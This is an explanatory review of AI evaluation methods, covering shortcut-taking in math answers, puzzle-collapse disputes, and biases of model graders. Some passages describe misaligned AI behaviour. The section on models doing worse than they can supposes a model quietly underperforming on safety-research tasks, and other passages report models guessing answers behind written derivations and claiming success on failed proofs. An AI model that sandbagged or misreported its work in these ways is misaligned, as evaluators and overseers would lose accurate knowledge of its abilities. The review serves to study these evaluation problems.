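Comparisons between models have a further problem, because three of the eleven models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were also the judges. Ren and colleagues left out a judge's vote on its own solutions, so those solutions failed only if both of the other judges failed them. Any other model's solution failed if at least two of the three judges failed it. The special rule is more lenient, so it can make the judges look better but not worse. Gemini's 8.2%, the bottom of the published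 range, comes from this rule. The lowest figure under the ordinary rule is Kimi K3's 11.0%.

The rule also affects the finding that Claude Opus 4.8 took shortcuts in 38.2% of its solutions, against 20.9% for the older Opus 4.7. Ren and colleagues checked this by using the same outside judge for both models, and got 35.2% and 20.4%, so most of the difference seems real.

Finally, the marking was loose. A number counted as right if it was within 5% of the reference, so 104 would pass when the correct answer is 100. This tolerance suits measured quantities in physics, but on a counting problem it accepts near misses, which a guess is more likely than a derivation to produce.

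### Forbidding shortcuts

If models take shortcuts merely because they are easier, then telling them not to should lead them to derive the same answers properly. Ren and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems in all three subjects. They wrote four versions of the instruction, each of which allowed the model to say that it could not solve the problem rigorously. The mildest and strictest results compare with the ordinary prompt as follows:

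| Instruction | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Allow a search only where it is the intended method | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Name the method first, then certify each step | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

With the milder instruction, accuracy fell by 1.7 points and derivation-adjusted accuracy rose slightly. The models lost some answers that had rested on shortcuts and kept the rest. The strictest instruction lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, of which 4.8 came from flagged answers and 3.4 from answers the judge had rated clean. In physics, where few right answers had rested on shortcuts, the strictest instruction cut derivation-adjusted accuracy from 26.7% to 20.9%. So an instruction strict enough to remove most shortcuts also stopped the models from solving some problems they could otherwise solve.

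Ren and colleagues infer that the models mostly could not have derived the answers they lost credit for. Their best evidence is that telling the models to prove that the answer is the only possible one did not raise derivation-adjusted accuracy on the hardest problems. The same instruction did raise it on competition mathematics, from 51.9% to 56.2%, which suggests that the models had been skipping derivations they were able to do there.

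Their inference is plausible, but a cautious model would also decline after reading that a guess earns nothing. In addition, the judge reads only the written solution, so a model could guess an answer and then write a derivation for it. Fewer flags might then mean better presentation instead of better reasoning.

### What human readers found

OpenAI gave Epoch AI, a research organisation, 29 unsummarised reasoning traces from its model o3-mini-high working on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with answers designed to resist guessing. Fourteen mathematicians reviewed them. Thirteen of the traces ended in a right answer, and in a substantial minority of those the model had skipped some of the intended reasoning by guessing, which Epoch calls "cheesing". In one case it conjectured something true and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it.

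But in most of the right answers, the mathematicians found no cheesing. They also judged that the model was not simply relying on memory, because it could find the relevant theorems even when a problem's writers had disguised which ones it needed. We can't estimate a rate for today's models from thirteen answers by a model from early 2025. The review is still useful because human experts read the whole trace and found the same habit that Ren and colleagues' AI judge reports.

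Around three-quarters of the 29 traces also contained hallucinations, mostly misremembered terms and formulas. Only 16 traces ended in a wrong answer, so at least five or six traces with hallucinations must have ended in a right one. The answer does not always depend on a false statement in the trace, so a reader who wants to judge soundness has to work out which statements the answer depends on.

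### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

When a question has only two possible answers, a model can get it right by chance, even without a clever shortcut. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping a word for a related one. For example, they cut "of a neural network" from a definition of *hyperparameter* that began "variable used to define the structure of a neural network". They then showed a model each version separately and asked whether it was correct, and why.

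GPT-5.2 correctly rejected 96.1% of the false definitions with its reasoning mode on and 96.2% with it off, but it explained its right answers better with reasoning on. Ejaz and colleagues read the explanations for 50 correct rejections and 50 correct acceptances from each setting. With reasoning on, all 50 explanations for rejections identified a real fault, and none of those for acceptances were wrong. With it off, 14 of the 100 explanations were wrong. Eight of these were for acceptances and 6 were for rejections, where the mistakes included placing the fault in a part of the definition that nobody had changed.

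The 96% score on false definitions is also much less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5.2 rejected most of the true definitions too. It accepted only 33.2% of them with reasoning and 16.3% without. The blind baseline for the false definitions is 100%, since a program that always answered "incorrect" would get them all right. Averaged over true and false definitions, GPT-5.2 scores about 65% with reasoning and 56% without, while random guessing would score 50%. So reasoning did improve the verdicts, but the evaluator needed the true definitions to see it.

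This makes the good explanations harder to interpret. A model that objects to nearly everything will sometimes object to a faulty definition, and with reasoning on, GPT-5.2 could then correctly identify what was missing. When it rejected true definitions with reasoning on, Ejaz and colleagues judged 62% of its criticisms coherent and accurate but based on too strict a standard. Its explanations were often better than its verdicts, so a reader who saw only the explanations would have overrated it as a judge of definitions.

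### From answers to proofs

An evaluator can stop guesses from earning credit by asking for proofs and marking those. In 2025, models looked much weaker when tested this way. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) asks only for whole numbers, and o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 paper (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*). The USA Mathematical Olympiad, for which students qualify partly through the AIME, asks for full proofs, and the same model scored 8 points out of 42 (19%) on it.

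That olympiad result comes from *Proof or Bluff?*, in which Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven reasoning models the six problems from the 2025 olympiad four times each. Two human experts marked every proof out of seven. Seven of the models scored below 5%. The best, an updated DeepSeek-R1, scored 30%, mostly from the two easiest problems. The markers often saw a model notice a pattern in a few small cases and assert that it always holds, which does no harm when only the final number is graded. They also remarked that the models almost always claimed success, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

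The fall from 99.5% to 19% is partly due to the olympiad problems requiring proofs and partly due to their being harder. Some of o4-mini's failures came from not finding a solution at all. Guo and colleagues marked the answer and the reasoning on the same questions, so their drop from 80.1% to 39.7% is a fairer estimate of how much answer-only scores overstated models' reasoning in early 2025.

A year later, the gap on this olympiad had almost gone. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a project that tests language models on new mathematics. An earlier version of the paper's abstract gives GPT-5.5's score on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad as 98%. The best score in 2025 was 30%. The two olympiads had different problems, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain such a large rise, so models did learn to write sound proofs of this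 kind. MathArena has since retired its competition tests, because models now do too well on them and may have seen the problems.

The olympiad score is good evidence that GPT-5.5 can argue soundly at that level, but not that it does so whenever it gets an answer right. It is therefore compatible with Ren and colleagues' finding that a fifth of the model's right answers rested on shortcuts. Their questions were often harder, which partly explains the difference. They also asked for a worked solution ending in a final answer, which a model can supply by guessing, whereas a guess is no use to someone who asks for a proof.

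### Research-level problems

The same abstract reports that GPT-5.5 scored 74% on research-level questions, but this was a different kind of test from the olympiad, where it scored 98%. MathArena's main set of research questions takes problems from recent papers, each with a single final answer, and marks only that answer. Dekoninck and colleagues warn that such questions can allow shortcuts or guesses. The 74% therefore has the same weakness as an AIME score, and the olympiad result doesn't remove it.

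In First Proof (2026), a group of mathematicians tests AI systems on whole proofs of research results. The problems come from mathematicians who have solved them but not published the solutions, and experts referee the proofs. In June 2026, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five of ten problems essentially right, and the best system got six or seven. So a model closely related to the one that scored 98% on the olympiad failed on about half of the research problems.

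In the October test, described in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), each system had one attempt at ten new problems, and about 30 referees marked the proofs without knowing who had written them. GPT-6 Astra solved seven. ProofCouncil, a system that combines several models including Astra, solved nine. First Proof presents this as an improvement of two problems for both. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against pooling the two rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring had changed. With ten problems in each round, a difference of two could also easily be luck.

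We can learn a lot from these results about whether models can produce sound research mathematics, but little about how often their right answers rest on bad reasoning. In First Proof the argument is itself the answer, so a system has no separate result to get right by guessing. The difference between 74% on final answers and about half on proofs doesn't measure it either, because the questions were different. To measure it, someone would have to repeat Guo and colleagues' procedure on research questions, marking both the final answer and the argument for each problem.

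Newer models seem more likely to admit that they are guessing. In MathArena's August 2026 questions, GPT-6 Astra gave 13 wrong final answers and presented all of them as guesses. Dekoninck and colleagues also asked models to prove statements that recent papers had refuted. In 168 attempts, Astra never claimed to have a proof. It said that the statement was false in 77 attempts and that it could not prove it in the other 91. An evaluator could use such admissions to separate guesses from derivations, but a score for final answers still gives full credit to a correct guess, even if the model labelled it as a guess.

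Computer-checked proofs remove the doubt about soundness. Lean is a programming language in which a proof passes only if every step follows by the rules of logic. Dekoninck and colleagues also tested models in Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which got over 90% of the final answers right in each recent round, proved 35.8% of the statements. Some of that gap reflects how much work it takes to write in Lean, since Claude Opus 5.5 did worse on the final answers but proved 47.2% of the Lean statements.

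Models succeed less often on problems that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and required a proof or disproof in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none. Companies announce their successes and seldom their failures, which leaves readers with "a numerator without a denominator", so Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list in advance.

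*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its October 2026 release, said its model had attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced full or partial results on 372. OpenAI supplied a complete Lean proof for 42% of these results, so readers can confirm that those arguments are sound without access to the model. They have to check the others in the ordinary way. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

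## How often does a wrong answer hide good reasoning?

A model can write out a correct argument and still give the wrong answer. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave models chains of true-or-false operations to evaluate, with a table defining each operation. Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong when the chains had seven operations. In all 31, it worked through every step correctly and then answered with the opposite of the value it had just computed. When Rao and colleagues put these solutions into new conversations and asked what the last step had produced, Claude gave the right value every time.

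Someone who marks only final answers can't tell these mistakes from guesses, but they are an unusually clear case. When a chain had only two operations, GPT-4o often answered in a word or two without showing any working, so those wrong answers hid no written reasoning. The score still understated what GPT-4o could do, because an instruction to look up each step in the table raised its accuracy on one operation by 62 percentage points.

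### Anthropocentric bias

Few researchers look at wrong answers this closely. Millière and Rathkopf think this is partly due to *anthropocentric bias*, holding language models to human standards without justifying those standards. They describe two forms. *Auxiliary oversight* is assuming that a model that fails a test of an ability must lack that ability. *Mechanistic chauvinism* is assuming that a success doesn't count if the model's method differs from a human's.

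Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers mistake wrong answers for a lack of ability because they are trying not to see human abilities in a model without enough evidence. Psychologists who study animals and children routinely look for other explanations of failure. An animal that ignores a mark on its face in a mirror may recognise itself but not care about the mark. A student who can't solve a problem in their head may be able to solve it with pen and paper.

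An evaluator could excuse any failure in this way, so an excuse deserves little weight unless it has passed a test. If something other than the ability caused the failure, the score should rise when the evaluator removes that cause, as it did when GPT-4o had to show its working.

### Causes of failure other than bad reasoning

Sometimes a model reasons well but gives its answer in the wrong format. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to work out how one coloured grid turns into another and to give the new grid as rows of numbers. If one row was too short, the reply was marked wrong, even if the model had found the pattern. Only a small share of the errors in that study were formatting errors like this.

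*Output limits* can lower accuracy much more. When Rao and colleagues allowed only 256 tokens per reply, accuracy on operations with unfamiliar names fell by 30 to 54 points because the models reached the limit before they finished. Cutting a solution off partway can even lead to lower accuracy than having the model write no solution at all. In *Broken Chains* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2, with half its usual token budget, got 17% of the answers right when the limit cut its reasoning short and 53% when it answered without writing any reasoning.

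*Unclear or missing instructions* can distort comparisons with people. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people outperformed language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as people. A handful of sentences can hardly have taught the models the grammar of nested clauses, so they probably had the skill already.

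A test may also require skills other than the one it is meant to measure. In the analogy problem "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", the last letter moves two places along, giving MNQ. Webb, Holyoak and Lu found in 2023 that a language model could match or beat the average person on such problems. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models did badly without a program to help them. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet, as Millière and Rathkopf point out.

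This disagreement is partly about what counts as analogy. The models failed at analogy if reasoning by analogy includes finding the second letter along in an unfamiliar order. If that is a separate skill, they may have failed only at counting. An evaluator has to decide this before the test, or they will end up choosing the definition that supports the conclusion they prefer.

Finally, the *answer key* can be wrong. In 2025, researchers at Apple marked models wrong for not solving some puzzles that have no solution. The mistake became part of a long dispute, described below.

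### Asking a model and measuring it

To answer a question posed in words, a model must understand the question and report what it has learned, besides knowing the answer. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested how much these extra demands affect assessments of a model's knowledge of language.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned that verbs agree with their subjects should give "are" a higher probability than "is". A researcher can read off the two probabilities, or quote the phrase to the model and ask which word is most likely to come next.

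Hu and Levy compared these methods on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three older ones from OpenAI. The tasks included predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible ending for "The archer released the" ("arrow" or "interview"), and picking the grammatical sentence from pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The two methods also agreed less as the prompt became less like a sentence to continue. Hu and Levy concluded that a model that fails when asked about a rule of grammar may still have learned the rule.

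The linguist Roni Katzir argued that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence because, unlike a person who misreads a sentence, a model doesn't benefit from more time. Reasoning models have since undermined that argument, because they do better when they can generate more text before answering.

These experiments used small or old models and gave them no examples to learn from. In 2024 Hu and Michael Frank repeated the comparison across models of different sizes and, according to Millière and Rathkopf, again found that direct measurement often gave better results. More recent work suggests that questions can also understate what much stronger models know. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested but failed to recall about a third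 without extra reasoning. With time to reason, models recovered up to 65% of the facts they could not recall directly. The study tested memory for facts, so it doesn't show how often wrong answers hide an ability to reason.

Evaluators can rarely repeat Hu and Levy's measurements on the best closed models because developers have stopped providing the probabilities. Other methods involve looking for hidden abilities in a model's activations, which requires access to the model's internals.

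### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) that reasoning models collapse on puzzles beyond a certain size. They used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step, and checked every move with a simulator. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 10 disks take 1,023.

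The models did well on small puzzles, did worse as the puzzles grew, and eventually failed completely. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. The models at first wrote longer reasoning traces for larger puzzles, but near the point of collapse they wrote shorter ones, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm made no meaningful difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

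In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design. Lawsen argued that long solutions run into output limits, and quoted a model that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also pointed out that another puzzle, River Crossing, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, yet the models scored zero for not solving it. The instructions for a third puzzle, Blocks World, asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a solution of any length, although the simulator accepted both.

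*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, confirmed that Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a revised version of their paper, but replied that most of their models had already collapsed on puzzles with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

The objection about output limits is weaker. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 8 disks takes roughly 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Lawsen's corrected calculation puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks. Abbreviation also can't explain the failures that Shojaee and colleagues describe in their reply. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. The models made moves that broke the rules, rather than leaving moves out as a model that stops early would. When the replication asked for only a few moves at a time, the models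 still failed at about 8 disks.

Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Several wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so a model can produce one without understanding the puzzle. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the models lacked a method. Shojaee and colleagues also found that supplying the algorithm didn't help, which suggests that the models mostly had trouble carrying it out.

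### Small slips over many moves

Even a solver that follows the right method will fail long puzzles if it occasionally slips. Suppose it gets each move right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi is then 0.99 raised to the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
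| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This solver's method never changes, yet its accuracy collapses at about the same puzzle size as the models' did. A sharp fall in accuracy on this puzzle is poor evidence that a model has stopped reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out one version of this explanation by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token, and its accuracy still collapsed. But that removes only the randomness in choosing tokens, and a model can make mistakes without it.

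Slips at a constant rate don't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but got through more than 100 moves with 10. River Crossing is even harder to explain this way. The imaginary solver would complete an 11-move solution 90% of the time, but Claude failed with three pairs after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of that puzzle. If so, the models depended on having seen similar solutions. The River Crossing result is probably the paper's best candidate for a failure to reason.

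*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a Communications of the ACM article that welcomed Apple's result, concedes that many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. It replies that people invented computers to do such work reliably. That is a good reason to want a reliable machine, but it leaves open whether a machine that makes mistakes can reason.

### What newer models do on the puzzles

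Later tests found higher limits for some models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a simple task a model could carry out in one reply. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Because models from the same year differed by up to a factor of 18, a collapse in one model is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues reported in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* that newer models still collapse on larger puzzles. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, and accuracy often fell by more than 50% past a certain puzzle size. They argue that a model that really followed an algorithm would get worse gradually, so an abrupt fall points to pattern matching. But the formula behind the table above, which is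 also in their paper, predicts an abrupt fall on the Tower of Hanoi even for a solver that follows the algorithm.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives better evidence about the cause. The models received ten disks, labelled in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't help, and an exact rule for which disk to move at each step. They only had to follow the rule for a set number of moves from the start, but their accuracy still collapsed as that number grew. Since the models already had a plan, difficulty finding one can't explain the collapse.

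Results on Blocks World, a block-stacking puzzle, have improved. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro succeed on it. Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning got longer in proportion to the plan's complexity, whereas Apple's researchers had seen models write less as puzzles got harder. The paper infers that the model works through the blocks one after another, but part of its evidence comes from summaries of the model's reasoning, which may not match what the model did.

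Bubeck dismisses Apple's result for models from GPT-5.5 onwards, though Quanta Magazine gives no test results to support this. The 2026 tests by Utsho and colleagues don't contradict him, because they used older models.

### Right rules and wrong grids

Evaluators can learn more about a wrong answer if they also ask the model for its rule. Mitchell's group did this in the grid study by Beger and colleagues, which used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around 16 simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had to give both the finished grid and the rule in words.

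The researchers sorted the rules by hand. An *intended* rule used the idea behind the puzzle, an *unintended* rule fitted the examples in some other way, and an *incorrect* rule didn't fit them. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent colours, sort them by code number and take the second. This fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer, but the code numbers were arbitrary labels.

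Each model saw the puzzles both as text, with numbers for colours, and as images. With Python tools available, the results were:

| | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text:** right grids | 75.6% | 55.0% | 60.4% |
| **Text:** share of right grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | about 27% | about 19% | about 27% |
| **Images:** right grids | 29.2% | 6.9% | 5.8% |
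| **Images:** intended rules | 40.0% | 14.4% | 23.5% |

On text, accuracy overstated how often the models had found the intended idea. o3's accuracy on text was slightly higher than that of people, who saw only images and got 73% of the grids right. But 27% of o3's right grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The researchers couldn't classify the rules behind another 19% of people's right grids, and leaving those grids out raises the human figure to about 9%.

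On images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, so accuracy understated their reasoning. The gap for o3 is 10.8 percentage points, so it must have stated the intended rule but got the grid wrong on at least 10.8% of the puzzles, which is at least 15% of its wrong answers. The same calculation gives at least 8% for Claude and at least 19% for Gemini. The models often misjudged the size of the grid in the image, which could make the answer wrong even when they had understood the rule.

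The rule a model states may not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues compared the stated rules with the grids and found that they matched in over 90% of the cases they examined, so the rules are useful evidence, though not proof. The comparison with people is uneven, because people never saw the number codes that led the models to unintended rules. Beger and colleagues accept this, and say they are questioning whether high scores on the text version show humanlike abstraction.

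Their models are now old. *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026) generates thousands of new puzzles around the same 16 ideas. Even the best recent model it tested struggles to solve every test grid within a puzzle. If a model solves some grids of a puzzle and misses others, it may have found a rule that only partly works or applied the right rule carelessly, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

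### When a model does worse than it can

Models also occasionally fail easy questions for no obvious reason. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that people find simple, in groups of four related ones. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. They got at least one of the four right in every group, but all four right in only 85.8% of groups on average.

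The errors behind these numbers look more like random mistakes than missing abilities. A model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random would succeed four times in a row about 89% of the time. If it could not solve some groups at all, it would have failed those even with four chances. Across all the models tested, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text.

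A model may also perform below its ability on some tasks without saying so. Suppose a model tried less hard at coding tasks described as safety research than at the same tasks described as ordinary product work. An evaluator who ran only the safety version would record the lower score and have no reason to suspect that the model could do better.

This is a harder problem than a token limit or a faulty answer key, because the evaluator can't find it by inspecting the test. Running the same tasks under both descriptions would show the gap, but an evaluator who doesn't know what makes a model perform worse may not think of the right comparison.

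### What a low score can establish

A low score is direct evidence that a model is unreliable on those questions under those conditions. Someone who plans to use the model the same way needs to know little else, because a solution with an illegal move at step 40 is useless whatever caused the mistake.

It is weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability, and its strength depends on how a model with the ability would have scored. Apple's researchers took 25 samples of each puzzle. With 10 disks, the imaginary solver that gets 99% of its moves right would fail all 25 attempts more than 99.9% of the time, so 25 failures are almost no evidence that a model lacks the ability. With 8 disks, the solver would fail all 25 about 13% of the time, so the same result is moderate evidence. With 5 disks, it would almost never fail all 25, so a score of zero would be close to conclusive. To find out whether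 a model knows a method, an evaluator should therefore use problems short enough that occasional slips don't matter. Longer problems test how reliably the model can apply the method.

If a model scores badly on solvable problems despite clear instructions and enough room to answer, and its written solutions go wrong at the step being tested, it probably can't do the task in that setting. A different prompt or more time to reason might still bring out an ability that the test missed. Success can be stronger evidence than failure, because one correct product of two random 20-digit numbers is enough to show that a system can multiply.

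## What if the quality of an answer is itself a matter of judgement?

A calculator can check whether a model has multiplied two 20-digit numbers correctly. Nothing similar exists for an essay, a piece of medical advice, a business plan or a proof in ordinary language. Somebody has to read the answer and decide how good it is, and because reading is slow, evaluators increasingly give the job to another language model. The grade then depends partly on the grader:

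grade = quality of the answer + bias + noise

*Bias* is error in the same direction across a whole class of answers, such as long ones, while *noise* is error that varies unpredictably from one answer to the next. An evaluator can reduce noise, but not bias, by collecting more grades, so a model that writes in the style a grader favours will still seem to think better than it does.

### Length, polish and confidence

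In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles and four judge models compare the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a clear winner, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer. When the researchers kept all summaries of an article to nearly the same length, the longer one won 57%.

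This doesn't prove that the judges were biased, since a longer summary may cover more of the article. The same doubt applies to *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, a study of advice about hip replacement. Each doubling of an answer's length multiplied the odds of a higher accuracy rating by about 16. Either the longer answers contained more correct medical information or their length impressed the assessors, and the results don't show which.

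Pairs that people consider equally good are more informative about whether a judge favours length. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, when people called a tie but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. People often favour length too. When judging relevance in Hindi, they preferred the longer response in 85.6% of cases. Most judges favoured length more than people did, by as much as 11.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, but two small models favoured it slightly less. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long answers, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice 419 times, and in 248 of those cases (59%) it chose the longer answer where the person had preferred the shorter one.

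Formatting and flattery seem to affect models more than people. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that people chose text with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose 57% of the time, while four of five judge models chose it 73–97% of the time. That comparison used only two people and 30 pairs. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), replies that flattered or agreed with the user were preferred by judge models about 75–85% of the time and by people about half the time.

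Confident writing also gets higher scores. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hesitant version of each. They told it not to change the scientific content. Six models then reviewed both versions, and all six scored the confident version higher more often than the hesitant one, by a ratio that ranged from 1.3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version, and 2.8% only in their hesitant one.

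Most of this effect looks like a penalty for hedging. The hesitant versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, against 1.5 in the originals, and all six reviewers scored them below the originals. Only two reviewers scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. A hedge can also change the claim itself. "The method improves accuracy" is a stronger claim than "the method appears to improve accuracy", so a reviewer who marked the second one down may not have been reacting to style alone.

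One might hope to rule out such biases by checking that a grader agrees with people. But on the original papers, Sonnet's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores better than the human reviewers agreed with one another. People may also share some biases. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from a 2020 experiment in which scientists gave lower ratings to the same abstracts when the English seemed non-native. (Their own six models showed little bias of that kind.)

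Seeing a model's reasoning can make a judge worse. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered factual questions and got 23.2% right. Several judges then assessed whether each answer was correct, with and without the reasoning trace. When Qwen3-8B was the judge, it accepted about 50% of the wrong answers when it saw the answer alone and 86% when it also saw the trace (calculated from the published rates).

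By contrast, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted 8% of the wrong answers instead of 29%. It also rejected 44% of the right answers, up from about 9%, so the change was partly a greater tendency to reject answers, whether right or wrong. Still, more of its verdicts were correct overall. When Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into the traces, nearly all the judges rejected more answers, even though the answers had not changed.

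An evaluator can find some of a judge's errors without knowing the right verdict. Zarei and colleagues showed each pair of length-matched summaries twice, in both orders. A judge that chose the same position both times contradicted itself about which summary was better. The most consistent judge did this in 24% of pairs and the least consistent in 53%. Choosing at random would produce a contradiction in 50%. The summaries were very similar, so often neither was much better. Allowing the judges to answer "equal", and making them assess each criterion before they chose, cut the disagreements between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

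### How well do models grade proofs?

Proofs should be easier to grade than essays, because mathematicians mostly agree about what a proof needs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs of olympiad-level problems with grades from human experts. Models had to label each proof as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The set contains roughly equal numbers of each, so guessing would score about 25%. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 54.0%.

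The same paper reports correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 between an automatic grader and human experts. Luong and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. This grader had a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem, which the models in the first test did not have. The correlations are also between average scores for each system over 30 problems, not between grades for single proofs.

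For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, making 48 solutions with grades from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises large differences much more than small ones. Two human experts scored 0.76 with each other, giving identical grades to 58% of the solutions and grades within a point of each other to 85%. Every model scored below 0.70 when given a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best score without them was 0.53.

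In the same study, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave on average 1.35 points too many when it had the reference and marking scheme, and its errors had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. On a seven-point scale, that much noise makes a single grade a poor guide to whether a proof is right. If the errors on different proofs are independent, averaging over 30 proofs divides the noise by √30, to about 0.4 points. The average is still 1.35 points too high, but it can rank two models well if the grader overmarks both by the same amount.

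Grading the same proof many times helps much less. When Ospanov and colleagues took the most common of 16 grades for each proof, Gemini's excess was 1.38 points. Across all the models, agreement with the experts improved by only about 5%. A model that overlooks a gap once will probably overlook it again, especially in this study, which used a setting that makes output less random.

Correlation can also hide a constant bias. A grader that scored every proof one point higher than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them, but it would pass some proofs that they would fail.

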